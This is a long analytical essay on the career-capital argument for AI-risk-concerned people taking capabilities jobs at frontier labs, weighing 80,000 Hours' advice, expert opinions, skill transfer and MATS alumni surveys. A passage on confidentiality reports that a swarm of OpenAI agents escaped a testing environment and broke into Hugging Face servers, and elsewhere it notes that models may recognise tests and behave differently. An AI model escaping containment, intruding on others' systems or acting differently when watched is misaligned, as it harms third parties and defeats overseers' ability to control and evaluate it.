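# The career-capital argument for taking AI capabilities jobs

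## The argument and its premises

The career-capital argument is that people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe can still have good reason to take a job making AI more powerful, because a few years at a company building it will give them skills, contacts and a reputation that they can later use to reduce the danger. The job might involve training larger models or finding cheaper ways to train them, and the person offered it may well believe that the world would be safer if such work went more slowly.

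A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. It includes pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data), scaling (building bigger models with more computing power and data) and designing better model architectures. Safety work is technical or policy work aimed mainly at reducing the risk of severe harm from AI. Career capital means the skills, credentials, connections, savings and character that let a person do more good in later jobs.

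The argument is about a type of job, not an employer, since frontier labs hire for much besides capabilities work. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes Carlsmith's move from a grantmaker to a role helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. People also argue about such moves, but the case for them does not depend on doing capabilities work now and safety work later.

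People disagree about where the line between the two kinds of work falls. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, discusses the method in its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Researchers widely regard the method as an alignment technique, a way of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and it has helped developers control their models. It has also arguably sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is more useful and attracts more users and further development. An engineer who improved the method could classify the work as either kind,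 because one definition is based on the work's effect and the other on its aim.

Capabilities jobs also differ in how much they speed up AI progress. In the 2024 rewrite of that review, 80,000 Hours judged that scaling contributes most to progress towards very powerful AI, and that better architectures, algorithms and data may also contribute a good deal. It judged that fine-tuning and building applications contribute less, but noted that good products bring in investment, which pays for more fundamental work.

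### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A capabilities job at a frontier lab builds career capital that is useful for safety work.
2. It builds more of that capital than the direct route would. The direct route means going into safety work, or training for it, without a capabilities job first.
3. The person will make the switch from capabilities work to safety work.
4. The switch will come in time to affect how the arrival of very powerful AI goes.
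5. The good that the later safety work does outweighs the harm of acceleration, that is, of bringing forward the date at which very powerful AI exists.

Most of the argument can be expressed as one inequality. Let *L* be the value of the safety work a person would do after some years at the lab, *D* the value of what the same person would do on the direct route over the whole period, *p* the probability that they switch in time, and *A* the harm of the acceleration they cause. The capabilities job is the better choice if *p* × *L* − *A* > *D*. This leaves out side benefits such as donations, and it counts someone who never switches as doing no safety work at all. It still shows why useful experience at the lab is not enough. As long as acceleration does some harm, *L* has to exceed *D*, which includes the value of everything the person would have learned elsewhere in those years. If the chance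 of switching in time is only even, *L* must be more than double *D*, even before counting any harm from acceleration.

*D* varies widely from person to person. It may be small, at least for a year or two, for someone every safety team has rejected. Others can readily take the direct route, even at a frontier lab. In late 2026, Anthropic invited professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for paid placements of six weeks to six months, intended to move them into AI safety research. It did not require a background in machine learning.

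People give other reasons for taking the same jobs, and these need to be assessed separately. Someone who hopes to influence a lab from inside expects to do good while employed there, as a colleague whose objections carry weight, and need never leave. Someone who wants to be able to warn the public values the job for the inside information it gives them. Someone who earns to donate values the salary and shares because they can fund other people's safety work. The reply that "someone else would do it anyway" is a claim that taking the job causes little harm, which would reduce *A* but not increase *L*.

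These reasons are easy to confuse in practice. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* urges frontier-lab staff to use expertise and influence that may soon disappear, and offers two former OpenAI employees as models. Jade Leung led governance there and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo was a policy researcher who went on to found the AI Futures Project. Their careers are good evidence that time at a lab can lead to influence outside it, but neither is an example of capabilities work followed by a switch.

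### Who has made the argument

Richard Ngo, who works in AI safety, made the general case in *The career and the community* (2019), an essay for effective altruists, who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. He advised most of them to spend at least the first few years of their careers building capital (skills, networks, reputation and money) instead of going straight to effective altruist organisations. His main reason was that people usually achieve far less in those years than they do later. Employers also spend money on new graduates and time supervising them, and Ngo guessed that a new hire takes between six months and two years to become a net benefit, though he called this guess very uninformed. He thought outside experience might plausibly make a person more than ten times as valuable in a direct role as they were on graduating, but he was very unsure of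 that too.

Ngo does not discuss AI labs in the essay. His examples are consulting, start-ups, doctorates and the World Bank, none of which he treats as harmful, so his reasoning has no counterpart to *A*. The tenfold figure compares a person with their younger self, but the case for a capabilities job requires a comparison with the same person after equal time on the direct route. Ngo also assumes that people can learn the most important skills in many kinds of job. If so, they have less need to work at a frontier lab. He warns that many people keep accumulating career capital without ever using it for their real goals, which is the worry behind the third premise.

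In June 2023, 80,000 Hours applied this kind of thinking to frontier labs in the original version of its review. It judged that for people early in their careers, career capital was probably the biggest effect of working at a leading lab, and that it generally mattered more than the direct impact of the work, because beginners have little impact, good or bad. It thought broad progress in capabilities was probably harmful, but that many roles advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do some good. Its warnings covered only marketing, commercialisation, fundraising and work that makes training very large models more efficient. It made an exception even for these roles if people felt "awesome" about the lab as a force for good. It was hugely uncertain whether it can be morally permissible to do a seriously harmful job for the sake of a net benefit, but guessed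 that recommending some potentially harmful capabilities roles was right.

Events at OpenAI then made 80,000 Hours more cautious. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after employees threatened to leave. Several senior members of its safety-focused "superalignment" team resigned the following spring, citing a lack of support. By May 2024 the public also knew that OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours decided that month to revise the review and published the new version in August.

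In the rewritten text, 80,000 Hours says that the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier companies probably accelerate progress towards very powerful AI. It advises readers to avoid all such roles, from research and engineering on more powerful models to product, sales, human resources and operations. It keeps the exception for people who trust the company's leadership and structures, but bases it on the belief that a particular company is good enough for its success to be good for the world, not on career capital.

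80,000 Hours still considers the career capital that AI labs offer among the best available for AI safety, and still thinks such capital can matter more than direct impact for beginners, partly because they have more time to use it. The career-capital argument for mildly harmful work now appears in an endnote. The argument is that so many people already work on capabilities that one more adds little, while the connections and learning let that person contribute much more to safety afterwards. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical acts, and it recommends trying hard to build the capital elsewhere, but it does not say the argument is always wrong.

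The advice has not changed since. The copy online in September 2026 still gives August 2024 as the date of the last substantial update. Later small edits added a mention of OpenAI's legal struggle over its structure continuing into 2025 and a link to Carlsmith's November 2025 post. But the list of leading companies still describes the summer of 2024, and the section on acceleration still says highly powerful AI could arrive in "the next few decades".

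Elsewhere the organisation has shortened that estimate. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026), the manager of its job board called it quite plausible that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on a very large scale, will arrive within five years. The board therefore stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It kept the junior ones because some charities in those fields teach habits, such as careful estimation of probabilities, that people can later use in work on AI. So 80,000 Hours still thinks career capital is worth building on a short schedule, at least for beginners, and that some of the relevant capital is available in jobs that do nothing to speed up AI. The five-year estimate is in some tension with the remark in its review about having more time to use that capital.

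80,000 Hours is also an interested party. It discloses in the review that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

### The dispute over the job board

The job board, a curated list of vacancies, has drawn more public criticism than the review. 80,000 Hours lists a job there if it would let someone work on a pressing problem or build career capital for doing so, and it stresses that a listing endorses the role and not the organisation. It advises against nearly all jobs that do serious direct harm, even when the person intends to do more good as a result. A role that does little direct harm inside a harmful organisation can be worth taking for the skills if it looks significantly better than the person's other options.

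One early complaint was that users could not tell which jobs were on the board for impact and which for career capital. A critic asked about this in a Twitter poll before September 2023, and 55% of the 140 voters said they had not known and thought it was important. The poll was small and self-selected, so it is weak evidence about the board's users, but the complaint did not depend on it. The critic accepted that a person might sometimes be right to take a harmful job in order to do more good, but objected to sending other people into one without their knowledge. The board's staff replied that they could not score impact and career capital separately because every role offers some of both, and they rewrote their explanations. The critic called the matter mostly resolved in September 2023, but in August 2026 called the board misleading again.

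The larger dispute was over OpenAI. In July 2024, Raemon (2024) argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, that the company had shown itself manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritize meaningful work on existential safety. Raemon would have removed Anthropic too, but thought that case less clear. The board's manager partly agreed, having also lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities, and said the board had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The manager reasoned that even a reckless company wants to stop its models leaking to competitors, and that the world is better off if it succeeds.

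Critics in the same discussion answered that a listing under the 80,000 Hours name works as a recommendation whatever its disclaimer says, and that anyone able to do good inside OpenAI would hardly need a job board to find the company. Others thought it clearly better for a job to go to someone worried about safety than to someone indifferent to it. 80,000 Hours reworded its disclaimers and kept the narrower set of listings.

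In another exchange, the manager said outright that the board's policy is not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies. Some opponents doubt that the jobs it does post at those companies are really safety jobs. Under the stated policy, though, 80,000 Hours does not act on the career-capital argument for capabilities work when choosing which jobs to advertise, even though it considers the argument in an endnote. This is sensible, because whether the argument works for a given person depends on how likely they are to switch and what else is open to them, and a public list cannot take account of either.

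### The eleven anonymous experts

Before writing its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it thought would be best informed for a written summary of their thinking on whether someone who wants to help prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. It already knew that these people held a range of views. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers in full in *Anonymous advice*, with minor edits and without names. It described the answers as likely to be a reasonable representation of the range of views in the wider group.

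That claim about range is fair. Eleven essays by well-informed people who disagree are a good way to learn which considerations matter and how each side answers the other, and because the answers are complete, readers can follow the reasoning behind each verdict. But the collection cannot show how common any view is, because 80,000 Hours picked people partly for their differences, which may overrepresent rarer positions, and half of those it asked did not answer. If, for illustration, six of the eleven leaned towards taking such jobs, the share among all 22 could be anywhere from 27% to 77%, depending on the views of those who did not answer.

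Anonymity probably made respondents more candid, but it also means that nobody outside 80,000 Hours can tell which of them worked at a frontier lab or held shares in one, which would be useful to know on this subject. The question was also broader than the career-capital argument. 80,000 Hours defined advancing capabilities as making AI systems better at some specific skills, which includes much ordinary machine-learning research as well as pretraining at a frontier lab, and several respondents gave different advice for different kinds of work. A reply in favour of "capabilities roles" therefore does not always support taking the job offer at issue here.

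The answers also predate the resignations at OpenAI and the shorter timelines that 80,000 Hours now uses. 80,000 Hours has since run two follow-up surveys for the review, but it links only to a write-up of the original survey.

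## Which skills, credentials and access carry over to safety work

The argument's first premise is that a capabilities job builds career capital that is useful for safety work. Economists have long studied the broader question of how much of what people learn in one job has value in another.

In *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), Becker divided on-the-job training into general and specific. General training makes a worker more productive in many firms. A machinist trained in the army is useful to steel and aircraft companies, and a doctor who interned at one hospital can work at another. Specific training, such as learning how one's own company works, raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Most jobs teach a mixture. Well over 90% of American airline pilots in Becker's day had received much of their training in the armed forces, which also taught fighter pilots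 combat skills that airlines didn't need. Becker reasoned that companies pay people with firm-specific skills more than they could earn elsewhere, in order to keep them, so these workers would take a pay cut if they left.

*How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008) models task-specific human capital, which keeps its value in any job that involves similar tasks. For example, a carpenter keeps more skill by becoming a cabinet maker than by becoming a baker. The model assigns each occupation a weight between 0 and 1 for analytical tasks and the remainder for manual tasks. A worker who changes occupation keeps a share of their task skill equal to one minus the difference between the two analytical weights, so someone who moves from a job with a weight of 0.75 to one with a weight of 0.5 keeps 75% of it.

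Gathmann and Schönberg studied the job histories of more than 100,000 German workers between 1975 and 2001, using surveys of what employees did at work to measure the distance between occupations. Displaced workers who found jobs in similar occupations lost 12% of their wages, and those who had to move to very distant ones lost almost three times as much. Workers also moved between more similar occupations as their careers went on, which fits the idea that a distant switch costs more after years of specialising. The published version of the study, *How general is human capital?* (2010), attributed up to 52% of wage growth to task-specific skill.

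These results support the view that skills are tied to tasks, but they cannot show how much a lab researcher would lose by switching to safety work. They compare wages across broad occupations, and a pretraining researcher and a safety researcher could easily fall into the same category. Becker's term "general" can also mislead here, because it covers any skill that other firms would pay for. Every frontier lab would pay for someone who can keep a huge training run going, so that person can move easily between labs, but this doesn't show that safety teams need the skill.

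In the model, a year of safety work carries over in full to later safety work of the same kind. If, for illustration, 75% of what a person learns in a capabilities job carries over, they have to learn a third more per year there than they would in safety work to end up equally skilled. If half carries over, they have to learn twice as much.

### Skills, role by role

Engineers who run large training jobs learn to spread computation over thousands of chips, diagnose failed runs and move enormous amounts of data. Safety researchers need these skills too. Some record and analyse a large model's internal activity, and others train models with deliberate flaws to practise finding those flaws. Companies also need engineers to build systems that monitor AI agents and to protect models from theft. The knowledge an infrastructure engineer loses by leaving is mostly specific to the lab, such as familiarity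 with its code and computing clusters. But the most advanced skills have little use outside the few companies that own the largest clusters, so an engineer's skills transfer almost fully to a safety team at another frontier lab and much less to a nonprofit or a university.

Post-training is closer to safety work. Developers adjust a pretrained model to follow instructions and behave as they intend, using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety researchers use the same methods to try to make models honest, or to get AI systems to help people judge answers that are too hard for them to check alone. Evaluation skills carry over just as well. Testing what a model can do and testing what harm it could do both require well-designed tasks, and both give misleading results if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

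*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes a career built on such skills. Tomek Korbak wrote a doctorate on using reinforcement learning to align language models and applied those techniques at Anthropic. At OpenAI he then studied how well people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. His career shows that post-training skills are useful for several safety tasks, but it is not an example of moving from capabilities to safety work, because he worked on alignment throughout.

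Architecture researchers learn how a network's structure affects what it learns, and how to design small experiments that predict what will happen at a larger scale. Both skills help with interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a network, and with judging whether a new design would make models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues tried to get companies to agree on limits to developing such designs. Few safety jobs consist of designing architectures, though, and the most valuable thing an architecture researcher knows is which unpublished designs work, but that is a trade secret. Expert 6, one of the eleven anonymous respondents in the 80,000 Hours collection, advised against work that makes training large models more efficient unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards, even when it would teach the person a lot.

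Product work offers less that carries over to safety. People who study how customers misuse a model, or who build safeguards against misuse, learn things that safety teams need. But people can also learn most other product skills, such as managing projects and understanding users, at thousands of companies that don't train frontier models. Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours collection was more critical of senior roles in fundraising, and in communications that build excitement about a lab's results. This expert thought these roles do a great deal for capabilities and teach little that transfers to safety projects. A fundraiser could later raise money for a safety nonprofit, and a publicist could explain risks to the public, but they could learn those skills outside a frontier lab.

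Expert 1 thought much better of labs as a place to train machine-learning engineers and researchers, and advised applicants to ask about safety teams as well. A capabilities role that includes some safety projects would probably teach more that is useful later.

The habit of relying on quick feedback may transfer badly from all the technical roles. Capabilities researchers can usually tell quickly whether an idea has worked by checking whether the model's scores go up. Some safety research has equally quick feedback, but some does not. For example, a model that answers honestly in every test may be honest, or it may have learned to recognize tests. Someone who has spent years improving a score has had little practice with such problems.

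### Safety research that looks like capabilities work

Expert 8 made the most optimistic case for transfer in the 80,000 Hours collection, arguing that the line between capabilities and safety is often too fuzzy to guide a choice of job. Over time, safety researchers have taken up approaches they once thought too far removed from extreme risks. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, and work on aligning existing deep-learning models were both marginal only a few years before Expert 8 wrote, but many people had since come to see them as valuable long-term bets. Expert 8 expected the same to happen to subjects that now look like capabilities work, including robustness, continual learning and human-AI interaction, and therefore wanted risk-aware people to train in a much wider range of fields.

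Research on getting models to learn from less data is a good example. It is an established part of machine learning, and it makes AI more capable. But an AI system that has to learn what people value will need good examples, and if these take a long time to collect, developers in a race may cut corners. Expert 2 made a similar but narrower claim about amplification, a family of methods in which people use AI assistants to help supervise more capable systems. Such work is closely tied to capabilities, and Expert 2 thought a complete solution to the safety problem would have to include it.

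Expert 8 also valued reputation. In this expert's view, safety researchers do much of their good by influencing the norms of machine learning, and researchers outside the safety field will have to adopt the most important safety insights. A risk-aware person who becomes prominent in an ordinary branch of machine learning would be well placed to persuade them.

This is a good argument against judging people by their job titles, but it does less to defend the jobs at issue here. Expert 8's list of promising subjects does not include pretraining or scaling, and people can study most of the subjects on it at a university. Expert 9, also writing for 80,000 Hours, thought that much of the best alignment work has implications for capabilities, but that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident. That claim is about research results, and researchers can still bring skills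 from capabilities work to safety work.

The historical argument could also justify almost any capabilities job, because nobody choosing a job today knows which subject will matter for safety next. Expert 5 had this in mind when warning against "paper-thin excuses about far-flung dreams of alignment relevance". Neglected subjects also take time to become part of safety research, and anyone who expects transformative AI within five years has little time to wait. A stricter test is whether an existing safety team would use the skill now. Post-training, infrastructure engineering and some architecture research easily pass.

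### Engineering skill when AI writes the code

AI may have taken over some of these skills by the time a person switches to safety work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of the company's production code (Stan, 2026, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*). By September it put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

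The gap between the two figures suggests that the ability to turn a clear specification into working software is losing value fastest. It was once a good reason for a safety team to hire someone from a lab, but AI now does much of this work. The ability to choose what to build and judge whether an experiment has shown anything is holding its value longer, since by Anthropic's count Claude leads only about a quarter of the company's research and development.

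AI agents also improve the alternative to the lab job, because someone on the direct route can now have them write much of the software for their experiments. This raises *D*, the value of what they would achieve without the capabilities job. Meanwhile, the engineer at the lab has spent years acquiring a skill that is now less valuable.

Lab staff get early practice in directing and checking large numbers of AI agents, often with models that nobody outside the lab can use yet. That practice could be very useful in safety work. As AI does more safety research, people will still have to check it, partly because the systems doing the research may be the same ones whose reliability is in doubt. Someone who has seen many training runs fail will know better where to look for problems when an agent reports success.

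AI is changing safety work, so for a person who joins a lab in 2027 and plans to leave in 2030, the distance that matters in Gathmann and Schönberg's model is between the lab job and safety work as it will be in 2030. Nobody can measure that distance yet. Coding fluency looks like the worst investment, and experience of judging research looks like a better one. But junior staff, for whom the career-capital argument is supposed to be strongest, have the least say over which experiments to run.

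### A frontier lab on the CV

A job at a frontier lab is also a credential, because it shows strangers that a selective employer hired the person. Governments give this credential weight. Besides Jade Leung, the UK's AI Security Institute has employed Jasmine Wang, who signed the letter with Korbak. Wang interned on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019 and later led a team at the institute. OpenAI hired Wang back in 2025, so labs respect experience at the institute too.

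Journalists and politicians also pay attention to people from labs. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew lawmakers' attention, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Funders of independent research probably value a lab credential too, especially when an applicant has published nothing on safety and the funders have little other evidence to judge by.

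Most of this evidence concerns people who, like Leung and Wang, worked on safety or policy at a lab, or who spoke out while there. A scaling engineer's CV is good evidence of technical ability but not of judgement about risk. Expert 3 told 80,000 Hours that conscientious people could do good by collectively refusing capabilities work until there is a better plan for alignment, and that those who take such jobs undermine this. A safety employer who agreed might count the job against an applicant.

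Former lab staff can also have a conflict of interest. 80,000 Hours warns in its review that governments and independent evaluators may worry about a candidate's history at a lab, especially if the candidate still has a financial stake in it. An evaluator who reports that a model is safe enough to release may raise the value of the developer's shares. If the evaluator owns some of those shares, critics can easily dismiss the report, even if it is honest. Selling the shares removes the financial stake, but the evaluator may still have friends at the lab or hope to be hired there again. A former employee who criticises the lab may instead be suspected of bearing a grudge.

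The conflict matters more as labs accept more outside scrutiny. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving third-party evaluators more access, according to NPR. Organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, could use staff who know how a lab works from the inside. But they also need the public to believe that their staff are independent of the labs, and each former lab employee they hire makes that a little harder.

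### Access and confidentiality

Much of what attracts safety researchers to frontier labs is available only to employees. They can use unreleased models and far more computing power than most nonprofits can afford, and they have experimental tools and colleagues of a similar standard. They lose nearly all of this when they leave. This access is a reason to do safety work inside a lab, but it adds nothing to what a former capabilities researcher can do elsewhere.

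Knowledge of the company lasts longer. Former employees remember how it decides to release a model, whose objections count and which technical approaches failed, so they can ask better questions than other people. But their duty of confidentiality usually continues after they leave, even if they never agreed not to criticise the company, and it covers many of the details that outsiders would most like to have.

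OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is an example of how strictly a lab may guard its information. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the company had fired them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (summarised in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

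The three were Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, and their own accounts are more complicated. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, to examine internal records, and Korbak was the technical contact for their investigation. According to NPR, Korbak wrote afterwards that OpenAI gave him only one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing.

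Balesni, who was also involved in investigating the incident, had been working across companies on commitments to keep models open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang, whose case involved no outside group, says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had access to the inbox for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked.

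OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR declined to comment. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the records that might do so are confidential. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

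The case is relevant to someone considering a capabilities job, whoever was right. Contact with outside safety groups was part of Korbak's job, and Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he was doing it. They ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with such groups. A pretraining engineer has no such duties, so would have an even weaker defence for sharing anything sensitive. The three were current employees, so their case is only indirect evidence of how labs treat people who have left, but a former employee no longer has a manager who can approve a disclosure.

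The same caution applies to connections, which are part of career capital. Expert 4 advised people who take capabilities jobs to keep friends who worry about AI risk, and an engineer who does so will have to be careful what they discuss with those friends.

Outside evaluators may gain some of the access that former employees lose. Korbak and colleagues say Altman had promised evaluators close to an employee's level of access, and they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to back out. OpenAI says it remains committed to bringing evaluators in. If it does, someone who went straight to METR could read internal records that a former OpenAI engineer is not allowed to discuss.

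## Whether safety roles offer the same training

The second premise compares what a person would learn in a capabilities job with what they could learn elsewhere in the same years. 80,000 Hours rates labs highly for career capital, but this does not settle the comparison because the rating covers every job at a lab, including those on its safety team.

### The hiring-bar objection

Joe Rogero rejected the career-capital argument in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI that exceeds human abilities. He had found the argument convincing until a coworker pointed out how good people now have to be to get hired by frontier labs. He concluded that anyone these labs hire for machine-learning research can probably already do high-quality research elsewhere. He added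 that labs are bad places to improve, with chaotic team structures, high staff turnover and little direct mentoring.

A person who clears the hiring bar has good alternatives, so *D*, the value of the direct route, is high for them. But a researcher good enough for both a pretraining team and an independent evaluator might still improve faster on the pretraining team. Rogero's conclusion therefore depends on the claim about teaching, for which he gives no figures.

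Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a fellowship that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced researchers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from January 2026, he said that people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 staff each, and he believed one manager in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Meeting with 18 people for an hour each per week would take nearly half of a 40-hour week.

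But Kidd's Anthropic example is a safety team, so thin supervision counts against labs' safety jobs as well. People also learn from their peers, and frontier labs have plenty of excellent ones, though they may be short of mentors. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the fellowship or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers.

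The objection also covers only people hired to do machine-learning research. Labs employ software engineers too, and an engineer who has never designed an experiment can't simply go and do good research at a nonprofit. itnews' *Google DeepMind Distinguished Engineer* quotes Feinberg, the engineer of the title, as saying that people need experience with frontier models to get a lab job, and need a lab job to get that experience. If that is right, most people hired to train frontier models have done something similar before, as Rogero supposes. Feinberg advised everyone else to start by working on what models need in order to run or on the products that use their output. This is one engineer's opinion at second hand, but it suggests that the newcomers with the most to learn are likely to start furthest from the work they hoped to learn, which is a difficulty for the career-capital argument.

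Newcomers may also find it harder to make a name at a frontier lab. Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs*, written by a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, argues that people who take a product job at such a lab instead of doing a doctorate tend to end up unnoticed in ordinary corporate careers. It also suggests that public work helps a career more now that so much of the industry is closed. The researcher has prospered by working publicly and may be generalising from that. Still, a pretraining engineer's best work usually stays secret, so a safety employer can't read it as they could a published paper.

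### The direct route in 2026

The closest substitute for a capabilities job at a lab is a safety job at the same lab, which gives access to the same unreleased models and computing clusters. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025), by a researcher about to join such a team, lists among the benefits a detailed understanding of how companies design and deploy frontier systems, and of the internal politics involved. People who make the career-capital argument usually credit capabilities jobs with this kind of knowledge. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the labs pay safety staff at the same rates as everyone else, and that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. A safety job doesn't teach someone to run a pretraining effort from start to finish, but few safety jobs require that skill.

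Rogero advises against these jobs too, because he thinks most safety work at the labs enables or excuses further scaling. He instead recommends independent organisations to people with machine-learning skills. These include METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. Some of them can compete on pay, at least for junior staff. Kidd believed METR was offering more than $300,000 for most roles, while he remembered FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, paying research scientists between $100,000 and $170,000.

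Governments also train people. The UK's AI Security Institute employs MATS alumni, one of whom, Joseph Bloom, leads its work on model transparency. Rogero also recommends NIST, the US standards agency, and the think tank RAND, since he considers policy and technical governance the most urgent and neglected problems. A capabilities job is poor preparation for a career in policy because it does not teach people how government works. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that governance candidates mainly lacked direct experience of government, such as knowing how a bill moves through Congress or which agency can regulate what. MATS did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, but the finding is unsurprising.

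University groups are another option. MATS alumni have joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Mila in Montreal, and groups at MIT and New York University. Kidd thinks many people should stay in academia through a doctorate, because fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average. A doctorate takes years, though, which is a serious drawback for someone who expects transformative AI within five.

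Fellowships are much quicker. The autumn 2026 MATS programme ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere. Fellows received $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Technical people with no machine-learning experience could apply if they showed strong reasoning and research potential. According to MATS, about three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so a fellow can get more than a year of supervised research in total.

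The main difficulty is getting in. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made roughly 120 offers, a rate of 5%. When the rate was about 15%, Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who could not find anything better to do. Kidd estimates that the Anthropic Fellows programme accepts about 2% of applicants.

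### What the alumni surveys found

MATS has followed its alumni more closely than most programmes, so its surveys are the best available evidence on where people who go straight into safety work end up. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (methods for keeping AI systems safe even if their goals are bad), 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only 1.4% were working on capabilities.

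That last figure represents one person. MATS originally reported that five alumni, or 7%, were working on capabilities, then corrected it. Two of the five had not finished the programme before winter 2023–24, so they fell outside the survey's scope. Two of the other three first answered in September 2024 and were not in the data behind the percentages. Adding those two would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but would skew the share upward, since other alumni who answered late were also left out.

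The three described their jobs as pretraining at Anthropic, a mixture of alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, and work on safety-boosting start-ups at an incubator. The incubator job is not capabilities work in the sense relevant to the argument, so even a corrected count depends on how people label themselves.

Nonresponse is a bigger problem than the erratum. About 85 alumni are missing from the 2024 results, and if all of them had left the field, the share doing safety work would be 36% instead of 78%. The true share is surely higher than 36%, but someone who has left for a pretraining team has less reason to fill in a safety programme's questionnaire, and possibly a reason to avoid it. The results probably overstate how many alumni stay in safety and understate how many go into capabilities work.

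MATS acknowledges this bias in its analysis of its 2025 survey, which had 123 respondents. It warns that an opt-in survey attracts engaged and successful alumni, and advises treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's effects. The 2025 data are also less useful here because the categories "AI safety org" and "frontier lab" overlap. Of the 106 respondents in the table that breaks these categories down by cohort, about 95% count as being at a safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab, so at least three-quarters must be in both.

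Some of the overlap is presumably people on labs' safety teams. But the lab figure is too high to be a count of employees, and the table doesn't separate safety researchers at Anthropic from pretraining engineers there, so the survey can't show how many alumni went into capabilities work. MATS's written summary also doesn't match the table. It puts the share at safety organisations at 50–80% or more, while every cohort in the table is above 80%.

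The same analysis bears more directly on training. When asked how the fellowship had helped them, 32 respondents named increased research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer. MATS concluded that alumni credit skill less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the answers about connections and credentials are added together.

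For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay avoided the problem of non-response by checking the public profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including MATS. About 80% were working in AI safety, and he estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, were at frontier labs outside their safety teams. These results roughly agree with MATS's own, but Clay calls them directional. He produced them quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as safety work, and he could only include people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. Some of the 30 may also have been in policy or operations rather than capabilities research.

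MATS now says that 80% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS says the figure covers people who graduated before 2025, so it is weak evidence about the newest fellows. Kidd also counts independent researchers living on grants. Some of them chose to work independently, but others may not have found a job. One respondent to the 2024 survey described independent research as grueling and lonesome.

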